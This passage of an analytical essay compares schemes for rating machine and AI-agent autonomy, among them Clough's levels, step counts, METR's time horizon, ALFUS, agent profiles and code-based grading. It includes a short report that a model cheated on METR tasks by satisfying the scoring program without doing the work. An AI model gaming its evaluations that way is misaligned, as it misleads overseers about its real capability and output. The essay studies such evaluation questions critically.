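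Both ends of the scale still depend on human control. Level 0 requires a remote pilot. At the other end, the team defined a fully autonomous aircraft as one that receives goals from people, turns them into tasks and carries those out without intervention, with "authority to make all decisions". That authority depends on permission, so an aircraft would lose the top level if an air force ordered its operators to approve every attack, even with no change to the aircraft's hardware or software.

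Manufacturers may use "fully autonomous" less strictly. General Atomics, which makes the Predator B, says the aircraft can fly either remotely piloted or "fully autonomous". But Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reports the claim, treats the whole Predator family as a step towards full autonomy. To meet Clough's definition, the aircraft would have to work out its own tasks from a goal, which is much more than flying without a pilot controlling it.

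### Counting the steps in a task

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) applies a complexity scale to AI agents that work on computers. It measures an agent's autonomy as the most complex task the agent can complete without help at a chosen success rate. The level therefore depends on the agent's results, whereas Feng and colleagues would set it by the role the agent's developers designed for the user.

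This scheme measures the complexity of a piece of work by counting the smallest steps in it that have a goal. The researchers start with a log of an agent's low-level actions, such as clicks. A procedure from earlier work groups the actions into these small steps, and then groups the small steps into larger ones. In their example, a run of clicks becomes a step such as "switch between colour themes", and a larger step covers editing the layout and theme.

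They calculate SR(*k*), the share of *k*-step tasks that the agent completes, and set its autonomy level at the largest *k* for which SR(*k*) is at least *H*, the required success rate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, steps succeed or fail independently, and one failed step ruins the task. It completes 81 percent of four-step tasks and 77 percent of five-step tasks, so with *H* at 80 percent it is at level 4. If it got each step right 98 percent of the time, it would be at level 11, so a small gain in reliability can raise the level a lot.

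The formula also lets an agent skip levels. An agent that completes 90 percent of one-step tasks, 70 percent of two-step tasks, 85 percent of three-step tasks and 60 percent of four-step tasks would be at level 3, although it fails the threshold at level 2. Wang and colleagues ask for statistical confidence in the result, which guards against a lucky score on a few tasks but not against an agent that really does worse on some simpler tasks. Such results seem possible in their data, since they find that agents struggle to retrieve information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

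They borrow their account of complexity from Wood, who in 1986 divided task complexity into the number of distinct steps, how the steps depend on each other, and how uncertain or changeable the surroundings are. They measure essentially only the number of steps, because the other two are difficult to estimate from the task descriptions in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Ten steps that an agent could do in any order therefore count the same as ten that each depend on the last. The count also leaves out most of the surroundings, such as a web page changing while the agent reads it.

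To check that the levels are in the right order, the researchers took pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels and asked a language model which was more complex. Its answers agreed with the step count in 82.6 percent of comparisons. Guessing would give 50 percent, and neighbouring levels are the hardest to tell apart, so the result is reasonable support for a rough ordering. It does not verify that tasks at each level are strictly more complex than those one level down, which was the stated aim, because the model disagreed with the step count in about one comparison in six.

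The check is also not fully independent. The researchers use "more complex" to mean that a person planning the task would expect more steps, so the language model was in effect estimating the same quantity that the procedure had counted. Agreement between the two supports the count, but it does not show that tasks with more steps are harder, or that an agent that completes them is more autonomous in any wider sense.

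The main finding on autonomy is that agents' success rates fall sharply as tasks get longer, even in software engineering, where agents do best and benchmark tasks are most plentiful. Agents show more autonomy in design tasks. They are better at self-contained work, such as reasoning and producing an output, than at finding information or coordinating with people. On the few coding benchmarks that allow a fair comparison, Claude models did better than GPT models, especially on tasks of medium complexity, though the researchers warn that this may not hold at other levels of complexity.

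Benchmarks contain few tasks from most other kinds of work. The study maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations. Most of the tasks concern computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, but only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples cover it. For legal work, the figures are 70 and 0.3 percent. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks have no more than six steps. An agent cannot demonstrate level 10 in a field whose tests stop at 6, so a low level there may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the agent's ability.

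Wang and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide what to delegate. If an agent is unlikely to reach 80 percent on "implement a reinforcement algorithm", their system recommends splitting the job into simpler parts for the agent, such as "implement rollout loop". Splitting alone may achieve nothing. The agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance with each of three four-step parts, but only a 54 percent chance of getting all three right, the same as if it had done all twelve steps at once. Splitting helps when somebody checks each part and has the agent redo the failures. The checker is usually a person, so the advice in effect lowers the agent's level on a human-involvement scale.

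### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, instead of by the number of steps. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a set success rate. METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

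A horizon of five hours describes the task, not how long the model runs unattended, and the model may finish in minutes. Employers can understand hours without learning a scale. Hours are also all the same length, whereas the step between Clough's levels 4 and 5 is not known to equal the other steps on his scale. However, a two-hour task is not necessarily twice as hard as a one-hour task.

Wang and colleagues object that completion times mix up the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who did it. A task that takes an expert ten minutes may take a newcomer a day. METR reduces this problem by using skilled people, but their abilities differ too. An easy task can also take longer than a hard one, as when copying out a thousand addresses takes longer than spotting the flaw in a short proof.

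A single time horizon doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The first figure, which is the one usually quoted, is nearly eleven times the second. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through those two points, gives the model about a 71 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one. The model would therefore fail many tasks much shorter than its 50 percent horizon and complete many longer ones.

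The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the same model's 50 percent horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March 2026, a correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

The tests no longer measure newer models reliably. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider those figures robust, and it seems to have published no newer horizon by early September.

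That range comes from a disagreement about what counts as completing a task, which more test runs would not settle. A model that satisfies the scoring program without doing the work has acted without human help, perhaps ingeniously, but it has not performed the task that people set. If autonomy is the ability to perform a *stated* task, the cheating runs should count as failures, which favours the low end of the range. Someone worried about what the model might do unsupervised would also want to know about the cheating, which neither number measures.

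### What complexity leaves out

The complexity of a task depends on how one describes it and which steps one counts. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees for a year reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and works a switch. That is three steps if one counts distinct steps, as Wang and colleagues intend to, but more than 50,000 if the thermostat repeats them 50 times a day and one counts every repetition. If one instead measures the task by how long a person would need to do it by hand, it takes a year, because the person would have to stay near the switch the whole time. By that measure, a thermostat has a longer time horizon than any AI model METR has tested. METR built its measure for a particular collection of tasks and never meant it for thermostats, so a horizon compares models only on work like the work in that collection.

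Another problem with step counts is that they come from logs of what agents did, so the same task could look more complex because a less capable agent attempted it. Wang and colleagues merge repetitive actions so that a clumsy agent's extra clicks don't count. But a detour, such as installing a program the agent turns out not to need, still adds a step because it has its own purpose.

A high score also does not measure how much a machine is allowed to do. Claude Opus 4.5 has the same time horizon whether it works alone all afternoon or has to ask before each command. Feng and colleagues make this point when they call autonomy a design decision. Conversely, an armed mine is as simple as Scharre's toaster and would score near the bottom of any complexity scale, yet it can kill someone with nobody able to intervene. A law that regulated only machines above a certain complexity would not cover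 it.

Defenders of complexity scales can reasonably reply that capability limits how much autonomy people can safely grant. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, so its low rank is a reason not to let it act alone. On this view, the mine is dangerous because it has far more freedom than its ability justifies, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. Wang and colleagues similarly defend their measure as a way for users to choose which tasks to automate and how closely to supervise them.

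However, the limit depends on how much harm a failure would do, which no complexity scale includes. A 50 percent success rate may be fine for an agent that drafts jokes, since its user can discard the bad ones. For an agent that pays salaries, even 99 percent could be too low. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds. The curve is not reliable so far from the two points that determine it, but it suggests that a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours would justify little autonomy where mistakes do serious harm.

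## Schemes that score both

Human-involvement scales put the calculator agent and the research assistant at the same level, while complexity scales leave out whether an agent has to ask permission. Several groups have therefore tried scoring machines on both. The most detailed attempt is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a US framework for robots and vehicles with no human operator aboard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored the working group, which first met in July 2003 and included the armed forces, government laboratories and contractors. Bruce Clough, who wrote the levels for unmanned aircraft, also contributed. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus published the group's metrics, along with many questions it had not settled, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007).

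The group first used "level of autonomy" for a machine's position on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. It later used the phrase only for human independence and called the combination of all three "contextual autonomous capability". Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to show why context matters. It needs nobody during a wash, but that is not enough for it to count as highly autonomous. Similarly, an ant and a robot could both get the top score for human independence. On this view, human independence is a fair way to compare the autonomy of machines only if they do similar missions in similar surroundings.

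### What ALFUS measures

The table paraphrases the group's summary of the three axes, which run from 0 to 10. Each of the middle rows covers several levels.

| Score | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote control | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple |
| Low | People make the decisions and set waypoints, and interact 66–95% of the time | Single skills or tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, with many workable choices |
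| Middle | People approve decisions and set tactical goals, and interact 36–65% of the time | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited planning on the spot | Changing but simple, with moderate risk |
| High | People set strategic goals, and interact 6–35% of the time | Team missions, with much planning on the spot | Fast-changing, complex and hostile |
| 10 | Almost no human interaction | Missions for several teams, planned entirely on the spot | Fewest workable choices, with the most change and uncertainty |

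Human independence has several metrics. One is the share of mission time during which people intervene, and another is the share of the plan they make in advance. A third ranks the orders people give, from controlling individual motors, through choosing a route, to assigning a whole mission. A fourth ranks how the machine communicates, from people deciding what it should communicate to the machine finding the right person and negotiating with them. The group also wanted to measure the operator's workload, and considered adding Sheridan's levels as another metric.

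The metrics for mission complexity cover tasks, collaboration, planning and situational awareness. Evaluators might count the subtasks and the machines involved, or estimate how much of the mission a machine can perform without an advance plan. A mission for a single vehicle can still be complex, and Huang and colleagues give the examples of driving through busy traffic and identifying one person in a large city.

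The group proposed measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would work. On flat, open ground every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions were safe to take, the ratio would be 4, and if none were, it would be infinite.

This ratio does not measure how hard a workable choice is to carry out. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel may be much harder to get through. The group therefore added a difficulty rating. A bridge only 5 percent wider than the robot, for instance, would count as "highly restrictive". Other metrics cover how fast the surroundings change and how well the robot can recognise what is in them.

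An earlier approach was to list everything that might matter, such as soil, slopes, obstacles, weather and radio interference. The list grew long but did little to settle how difficult an environment was, because the effect of one factor can depend on others. Clay, for example, may be easy to cross when dry but nearly impassable for a light vehicle after hard rain.

### From many metrics to one number

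Evaluators score a machine by splitting its mission into smaller and smaller tasks until each is specific enough to judge. They score the smallest tasks on every metric, then average the results for each larger task and finally for the whole mission, giving more weight to whatever matters more.

The group's sketch of a software tool shows how unfinished this step was. In a reconnaissance mission, one small task scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2. The tool divides the weighted total by the number of metrics, giving (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights and give 7.1. With the tool's formula, a task that scored 10 on both metrics would average 11. Huang and colleagues list as an open question whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. Until someone wrote better guidelines, they allowed only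 two weights, 0 for irrelevant metrics and 1 for all others.

They also point out that an average is sometimes the wrong calculation. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly cannot carry out advanced tactics, however good its tactical software is, so for such a robot they would use the lower of the two scores.

Huang and colleagues think that averaging the three axes (human independence, mission and surroundings) into a single index is possible but probably oversimplifies. An appendix explores a scheme that gives each axis 0 to 3 points and adds them up, assuming that every point is worth the same. A machine with 3 points for human independence and none for the other axes then reaches level 3, as does a machine with 1 point on each axis. The first does the simplest possible task with little help, while people make the second one's decisions and set its waypoints.

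### Choosing the weights

An example with two invented robots and invented scores shows how much depends on the weights. Robot A cleans an empty warehouse at night and rarely needs help. Robot B searches damaged buildings with other robots, and its operators often step in.

| Robot | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
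|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.67 | 6.4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, B leads by one point. If human independence gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two axes get 0.2 each, A leads by 1.4. If the two complexity axes share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the weight on human independence exceeds four ninths (about 0.44).

Whether the weight on human independence should be above or below 0.44 depends on what the buyer wants, not on the robots. The warehouse's owner may want to do without night staff and so give it a high weight. A rescue service has good reason to give it a low one.

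Huang and colleagues would let each programme choose weights according to what is critical to it. That is sensible when one buyer is comparing bids, but it makes the total a poor common standard, because two programmes could rank the same robots in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

Averaging is doubtful even if everyone agrees on the weights, because most of the scores are ordinal. Some workshop participants suggested a logarithmic scale for human involvement, which would space the levels differently. If each step above level 5 on that axis counted double, A's score of 9 would become 13 and its equal-weight average would rise to 6, ahead of B's 5.67.

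The group saw that different machines could reach the same total. Huang and colleagues compare three designs that each total 15, with scores for human independence, mission and surroundings of 5, 5 and 5; 8, 2 and 5; and 6, 7 and 2. They leave open whether the total is a useful indication of capability. The total would not be much help to a designer planning for rough ground, where the third design's score of 2 for surroundings matters more.

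### Axes that overlap

Keeping the three scores separate avoids the argument about weights, but only if evaluators can score each axis independently. The working group found this difficult. For example, a wall in a robot's path is part of its surroundings, but getting past it is part of the robot's mission. If evaluators count the wall on both axes, it gets double weight in any average. The group decided against merging the two axes but did not agree on a rule for what belongs on each.

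Participants also disagreed about whether a mission's complexity depends on how much of it people do. Some argued that a mission has the same requirements whoever performs it. Others replied that people and machines handle tasks differently, so the list of smaller tasks could change, and the complexity score with it.

Environmental scores may not carry over from one machine to another, because the same course can be harder for one than for another. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but only the small one can use a narrow bridge. Huang and colleagues lean towards comparing machines within categories, such as aircraft or urban vehicles, but they do not settle how narrow a category should be. A category that is too narrow may contain too few machines to compare.

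Some of the metrics had no working scale either. The group rated an operator's workload as low, medium or high, then asked whether to judge it by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks, or how long the operator could look away. Huang and colleagues also say that scoring a machine on all its missions in every environment would take "an enormous amount of effort". The non-contextual model by Durst and colleagues avoids that effort.

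Another scheme uses operational complexity, degree of automation and operator presence, which it splits into responsibility on board and responsibility at a remote control centre. This separates cases that a single score for human independence might merge. For example, two ferries could have equally capable automation, but if one has a crew aboard and the other has operators ashore, only the first has someone who can walk to the engine room when a pump fails.

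A simpler scheme is a grid of five levels of automation by five levels of "technical autonomy", which its developers treat as separate from how much of the work the machine takes over. Each machine belongs in one of 25 cells, so the two levels don't have to be added together. But a summary of the grid can still leave out one of the two scales. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes the grid in a table comparing level schemes, but lists only a single column of levels, under the heading of human oversight. These run from decision support, through approval and veto, to independent action, much like Sheridan and Verplank's. That is reasonable in a table about oversight, but someone who saw only the table would not know that two machines at the same level could belong in different cells.

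### Profiles of AI agents

Researchers have proposed similar schemes for AI models. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", grades progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches people at most mental tasks. It scores systems on performance, generality and autonomy. Performance ranges from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than every human. Generality is either narrow or general.

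A system did not have to be autonomous to reach a performance level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes autonomy as a separate dimension of how people and the system interact, so a model could in principle perform at a very high level and still only give advice. Performance and autonomy became connected when someone put a model to use. In the 2024 conference version, Morris and colleagues discuss how capability levels interact with autonomy and risk, and stress choosing carefully how people and highly capable systems work together. Feng and colleagues later drew a similar distinction by calling autonomy a design decision.

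Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They give it six levels, from no ability at any task to the whole range of human mental work. They also score agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and "efficacy" (how far they can affect their environment). The four scores form an agent's profile. Their examples are AlphaGo (a program that plays Go), two language models from before 2025, and a Waymo self-driving car.

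| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles give a partial order that ranks three of the six pairs of systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and the Waymo car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four. The other three pairs can't be ranked. The car, for example, scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but can do fewer kinds of task.

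Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use each score for a different purpose. Autonomy would guide how closely people monitor an agent, and efficacy would guide the safety requirements. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people intended, while generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough. A single level could not guide all four decisions, because an agent that drafts text on any subject and a robot that moves heavy loads in one factory might have the same total but give a regulator different concerns.

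Even their score for autonomy alone depends on how evaluators describe the task. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but it gets a 3 because people start and end its games, fix technical problems and make sure it follows tournament procedure. By Scharre's definition, it is autonomous at playing Go but not at running a tournament.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score has a different problem, because it already combines how much an agent can change its environment with what kind of environment it is.

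| Impact | Simulated environment | Real environment, through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. Otherwise, each step down or to the right adds one point, so the table adds two ordinal scores with equal weights. Complete control over a game world scores 3, the same as a constrained robot in a real kitchen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide and accept that the weightings may need to change.

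The matrix also has no obvious column for an agent that acts on the real world through software alone. One of the paper's examples is a financial program that makes trades worth millions of dollars. It handles no physical objects and needs no person to carry out its decisions, but its effects are not simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores a 3 partly because it can act directly through other software, although the middle column is for agents that act only through people.

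The profiles are based on judgment rather than tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest ways to measure the dimensions, such as the length of the plans an agent can carry out, but say that choosing and validating metrics remains a major task. They also recommend regular reassessment, because new tools or a new setting can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same.

### Scoring an agent from its code

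Cihon and colleagues score AI agents without running them, by reading the source code of applications that developers built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They define autonomy as the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, but grade both an agent's possible impact and the oversight it gets.

Impact has two attributes, actions and environment. An agent gets the lowest grade for actions if it can only converse, the middle grade if it has a fixed set of tools, and the highest if it can run any code. The environment grade depends on whether the agent runs in a sealed-off part of the computer and whether developers have also restricted its memory or internet access.

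The other three attributes concern oversight. One is whether the agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Another is whether developers fixed the sequence of interactions between agents, limited its length, or left it open-ended. The last is whether users can see what the agent is doing. A display for users gives the lowest autonomy grade, logs give the middle one, and no records give the highest.

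Many of the answers are in a few lines of settings. For example, an AutoGen agent has a human input setting that can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers used evidence like this to grade ten applications. Eight got the highest grade for actions, seven for environment, seven for not consulting people and three for open-ended interaction. None got the highest grade for lack of visibility, because all ten kept at least some records.

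The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for the sequence of interactions, 0.65 for human input and 0.60 for environment, but only 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions. The low figure for actions is a serious weakness, because an agent's impact depends heavily on what it can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings do not show everything.

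Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running an agent to see what it does. It also mostly measures what developers allow an agent to do, which Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation cannot separate from what the agent is able to do. But the code may not show how an agent behaves in a complex setting, or whether the person it consults is paying attention. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information, but their three grades provide no way to decide.

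### Matching a machine to a job

A profile is most useful for checking whether a machine suits a particular job. Huang and colleagues propose that the risk of a mission grows with the gap, on any axis, between what the mission requires and what the machine can do. In the constructed example, a rescue mission might require at least 3 for human independence, 6 for mission complexity and 5 for environmental complexity. Robot B, with 4, 7 and 6, meets all three requirements, while Robot A, with 9, 2 and 3, falls short on mission complexity and environmental complexity.

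Averaging the scores would hide the failure. With equal weights, the requirement and robot A both average 4.67. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the requirement averages 4.0 and A averages 6.4. Comparing the scores axis by axis avoids this mistake and requires no weights or assumptions about the distance between levels. Evaluators only have to score the job and the machine on the same scales.

The drawback of a profile is that it often does not show which of two machines is more autonomous, sometimes even when the answer seems obvious. Of the applications that Cihon and colleagues graded, Letta got the highest grade on four of the five attributes, while GraphRag_Ollama got the lowest grade on three and the middle grade on two. Most people would call Letta more autonomous. But Letta has a display for its users, which gives it a lower grade than GraphRag_Ollama for visibility, so the strict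 rule leaves the two unranked.

Weights can help in such a case if people report how much the result depends on them. If the grades count as 1, 2 and 3 and the other four attributes share the remaining weight equally, Letta stays ahead unless visibility gets more than about 64 percent of the total. Few people would give it that much, so the ranking is fairly safe, although it still treats the grades as evenly spaced. The ranking of robots A and B is much less safe, because it reverses at a weight that a reasonable buyer might well choose. A buyer would have to understand the attributes and the weights to use this information, whereas a single level takes only a moment to read.

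## Why one level cannot describe a system with many functions

ALFUS scores human independence separately from complexity, but it still averages that independence over everything a machine does. Many machines need people for some of their work and not for the rest. A surveillance drone might fly itself over a valley, search its own video for vehicles and propose a few for a closer look, after which its operator chooses which one it inspects. An engineer could reasonably give flying, searching and choosing different levels.

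The argument against a single level starts from cases like this one:

1. A system performs several functions at once.
2. People and machines can divide the work differently in each function.
3. A level for the whole system therefore needs a rule for combining the levels of its functions.
4. No such rule is neutral, because reasonable rules disagree and nothing about the system shows which is right.
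5. A single level therefore misdescribes a system whose functions are at different levels.

### A drone at levels 3, 7 and 9

The drone fits the first two premises. It keeps flying while it searches, and it can fly without help even though it cannot choose what to inspect. On the 2000 version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, flying is at level 7 if the drone steers itself and always shows the operator where it has gone. Searching is arguably at level 9, because the software decides which vehicles to report. Choosing is at level 3, because the drone offers the operator a short list and waits.

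A second drone needs its operator's approval for each leg of its route, each new area it searches and each vehicle it inspects, so all three of its functions are at level 5. The table shows four ways to give each drone one level.

| Rule | First drone (7, 9, 3) | Second drone (5, 5, 5) | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest level | 9 | 5 | First |
| Take the lowest level | 3 | 5 | Second |
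| Take the average | 6.3 | 5 | First |
| Count only the choice of vehicle | 3 | 5 | Second |

Someone worried about what a machine does unseen has reason to use the highest level. The lowest level matters more to someone who wants to leave the drone unattended, because the mission stops at whichever function has to wait for a person. The average rounds to level 6, where the machine gives a person limited time to veto an action, but none of the first drone's functions works that way.

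Averaging levels is harder to justify than averaging temperatures, because levels, unlike degrees, are not equal units. Every summary loses information, and people still use a week's average temperature even though it hides the cold nights. With the drones, however, the choice of rule also changes which one ranks higher, much as the choice of weights did for the warehouse and rescue robots.

A better objection is that a scheme can pick one function and say so. The Pentagon's directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, whatever else the weapon does by itself. That label does not misdescribe a weapon if people read it as describing only target selection. The argument therefore shows only that a level misleads when people take it for the autonomy of the whole system. A level can still describe one function or answer one buyer's question. The argument also does not apply to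 systems like the second drone, because all four rules give it the same level.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The argument has had support inside the US defence establishment since 2012, when the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the task force that wrote it. The ten other members included three retired generals and admirals, several university researchers, and people from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the arms companies Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The task force's recommendations did not bind the Pentagon.

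The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them of little help in design. It noted that some functions may need a person in the loop while the machine handles others. A system can therefore be "in more than one discrete level simultaneously" at any stage of a mission, and dividing the mission into shorter stages would not prevent this.

The task force also objected to how the armed services used levels. They had turned the scales into development plans, with milestones based on the computer functions each level needed. The task force thought this led designers to add functions to the machine without asking which combination of person and machine would do the job best. The resulting systems coped badly with surprises, and the services had to add staff to compensate. The task force also complained about the time and money spent on competing definitions,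 and thought that levels added to commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. It replied that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

The task force was in a good position to judge because it had heard from the services, their laboratories and their contractors. But it had better evidence that the designs were bad than that levels caused them. It mentions rising staff costs and deaths from friendly fire as results of brittle automation, which engineers could have built without any scale. It also accepts that Sheridan created his levels to describe how people and machines were interacting at a given time, not as milestones. All of this could support using levels more carefully at the Pentagon, but the task force went further and proposed replacing them with a framework for deciding who does what.

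The task force calls autonomy a continuum that runs from complete human control of every decision to light supervision of a machine that handles many functions. This fits awkwardly with the argument that one level cannot describe a system with many functions. A continuum is less coarse than a set of levels, but it still gives each system a single position, so engineers would still need a rule for combining the first drone's flying, searching and choosing.

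The two claims are compatible if the continuum applies to each function separately, or if it describes only the two extremes. A drone that does everything itself ranks above one whose operator does everything. Drones between these extremes are harder to rank, because one may handle the flying and another the searching. Counting the delegated functions would put both on one scale, but only by treating flying and searching as equally important.

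### Whether the levels are in order

Bradshaw and colleagues took up the board's advice in 2013 and added seven reasons of their own. Their judgment was not independent of the board's, because one of the four authors, David Woods of Ohio State University, had also served on the task force. Some of their reasons concern what levels leave out. They object that levels give designers little guidance, do not account for teamwork or for whether people can understand the machine, and encourage people to picture simultaneous activities as a sequence. A defender of levels could accept most of this and reply that a short label was never meant to do all of these things.

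Their claim that levels are not consistently in order is more serious, because the purpose of an ordinal scale is to rank things. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already argued this in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) by comparing two steps of a decision, finding the options and selecting one. A machine that filters the options may have more power than the person who selects one, if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, even though finding options seems like the lesser job.

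Suppose the valley contains 40 vehicles. The first drone lists three, and the operator picks one, so the software has ruled out 37 vehicles and the operator two. A third drone shows its operator all 40, recommends one, and goes to inspect it after five minutes unless the operator picks another. The third drone is at level 6 for choosing a vehicle and the first is at level 3, although the third drone's operator can send it to any vehicle in the valley.

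That order is right if the levels rank permission to act, since the first drone cannot inspect anything until its operator chooses and the third drone can, but it is wrong if they rank influence over which vehicle gets inspected. The example would not be a problem for a scale that ranked only permission, but it is for Sheridan and Verplank's, because its levels also differ in what the person sees beforehand and learns afterwards. Johnson and colleagues ask whether starting an action should count for more than telling someone about it, and answer that it probably depends on what the machine starts and what the person needs to know.

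They also show that whether a machine counts as autonomous depends heavily on what "autonomy" means. Their example is a machine near the middle of the scale that can do every part of a task, but only as its operator requests and approves. Its level would be read as semi-autonomous. The machine is fully self-sufficient, but they would say it has no self-directedness. The objection holds against this ten-level scale and others that mix several measures. It does not rule out an ordinal scale that ranks one function by one measure, such as permission.

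### What automation leaves for the operator

Another reason Bradshaw and colleagues give is that a machine can't take over a person's activity and leave everything else unchanged. They call the belief that it can the substitution myth. The owner of a household robot may no longer do the chore, but has to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and correct it. Writing an essay on a computer takes different skills from writing with a pencil, and it speeds up some parts of the work and slows down others, for example when the power goes out.

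Automating the drone's flying and searching would change the operator's work in a similar way. An operator who flew the drone by hand while watching the video would know which slopes fog had partly obscured. An operator who receives only a list of vehicles has to work out whether a short list means that the valley has few vehicles or that the search was poor. Checking the software is a task that did not exist when the operator did the searching.

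Automation may not make the operator less busy either. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to do more work, or do it faster. Suppose an operator who flew by hand could examine ten vehicles an hour, and the automated drone can propose 60. If each proposal takes 45 seconds to judge, the operator spends 45 minutes of every hour on judgments alone, even though two functions have moved up the scale.

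Levels can still be useful. Parasuraman and colleagues, who promoted them, also start from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Level 7 can still correctly describe who flies the drone, even if automating the flying has made it harder to judge the vehicles.

Dependence between functions undermines any rule for combining their levels. An average with fixed weights assumes that a level in one function means the same whatever happens in the others. The first drone's operator chooses one of three vehicles after the software has narrowed the list from 40. If the operator had done the narrowing, the same choice would have been the last step of the operator's own judgment. The choice gives the operator much less control when the software narrows the list, so no fixed weight for choosing would be right in both cases. The list of functions can change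 too, since the automated drone's operator checks the software and the hand-flown drone's operator does not. These problems support the fourth premise more strongly than the disagreement between rules does alone.

### Grading each function

One way to avoid the problem of combining levels is to keep them separate. The model by Parasuraman and colleagues divides a task into four stages based on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each stage gets its own level of automation, so the result is a profile of four levels. The table gives the profile for the drone's task of finding and inspecting vehicles.

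| Stage | What the drone does | What the operator does | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sweeps the valley with its camera | Sets the area to search | High |
| Analysing it | Picks out vehicles and ranks them | Can check the video | High |
| Deciding | Lists three vehicles | Chooses one | Low |
| Acting | Flies to the vehicle and circles it | Can call the drone back | High |

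An airliner's collision-avoidance system has a different profile. It tracks nearby aircraft, identifies which ones are a danger and issues an instruction to climb or descend, but the pilots usually fly the manoeuvre. Its first three stages are highly automated, but the last is not. A single level might put this system and the drone in the same class. Their profiles show that the drone needs an operator who can judge a vehicle from a picture, while the airliner needs pilots who react quickly and correctly to an instruction.

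Neither profile ranks above the other, because each is higher at one stage. Ten levels at each of four stages give 10,000 possible profiles, and the strict rule cannot rank most pairs. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a single ranking of machines, but a designer deciding what training or screens an operator needs does not require one.

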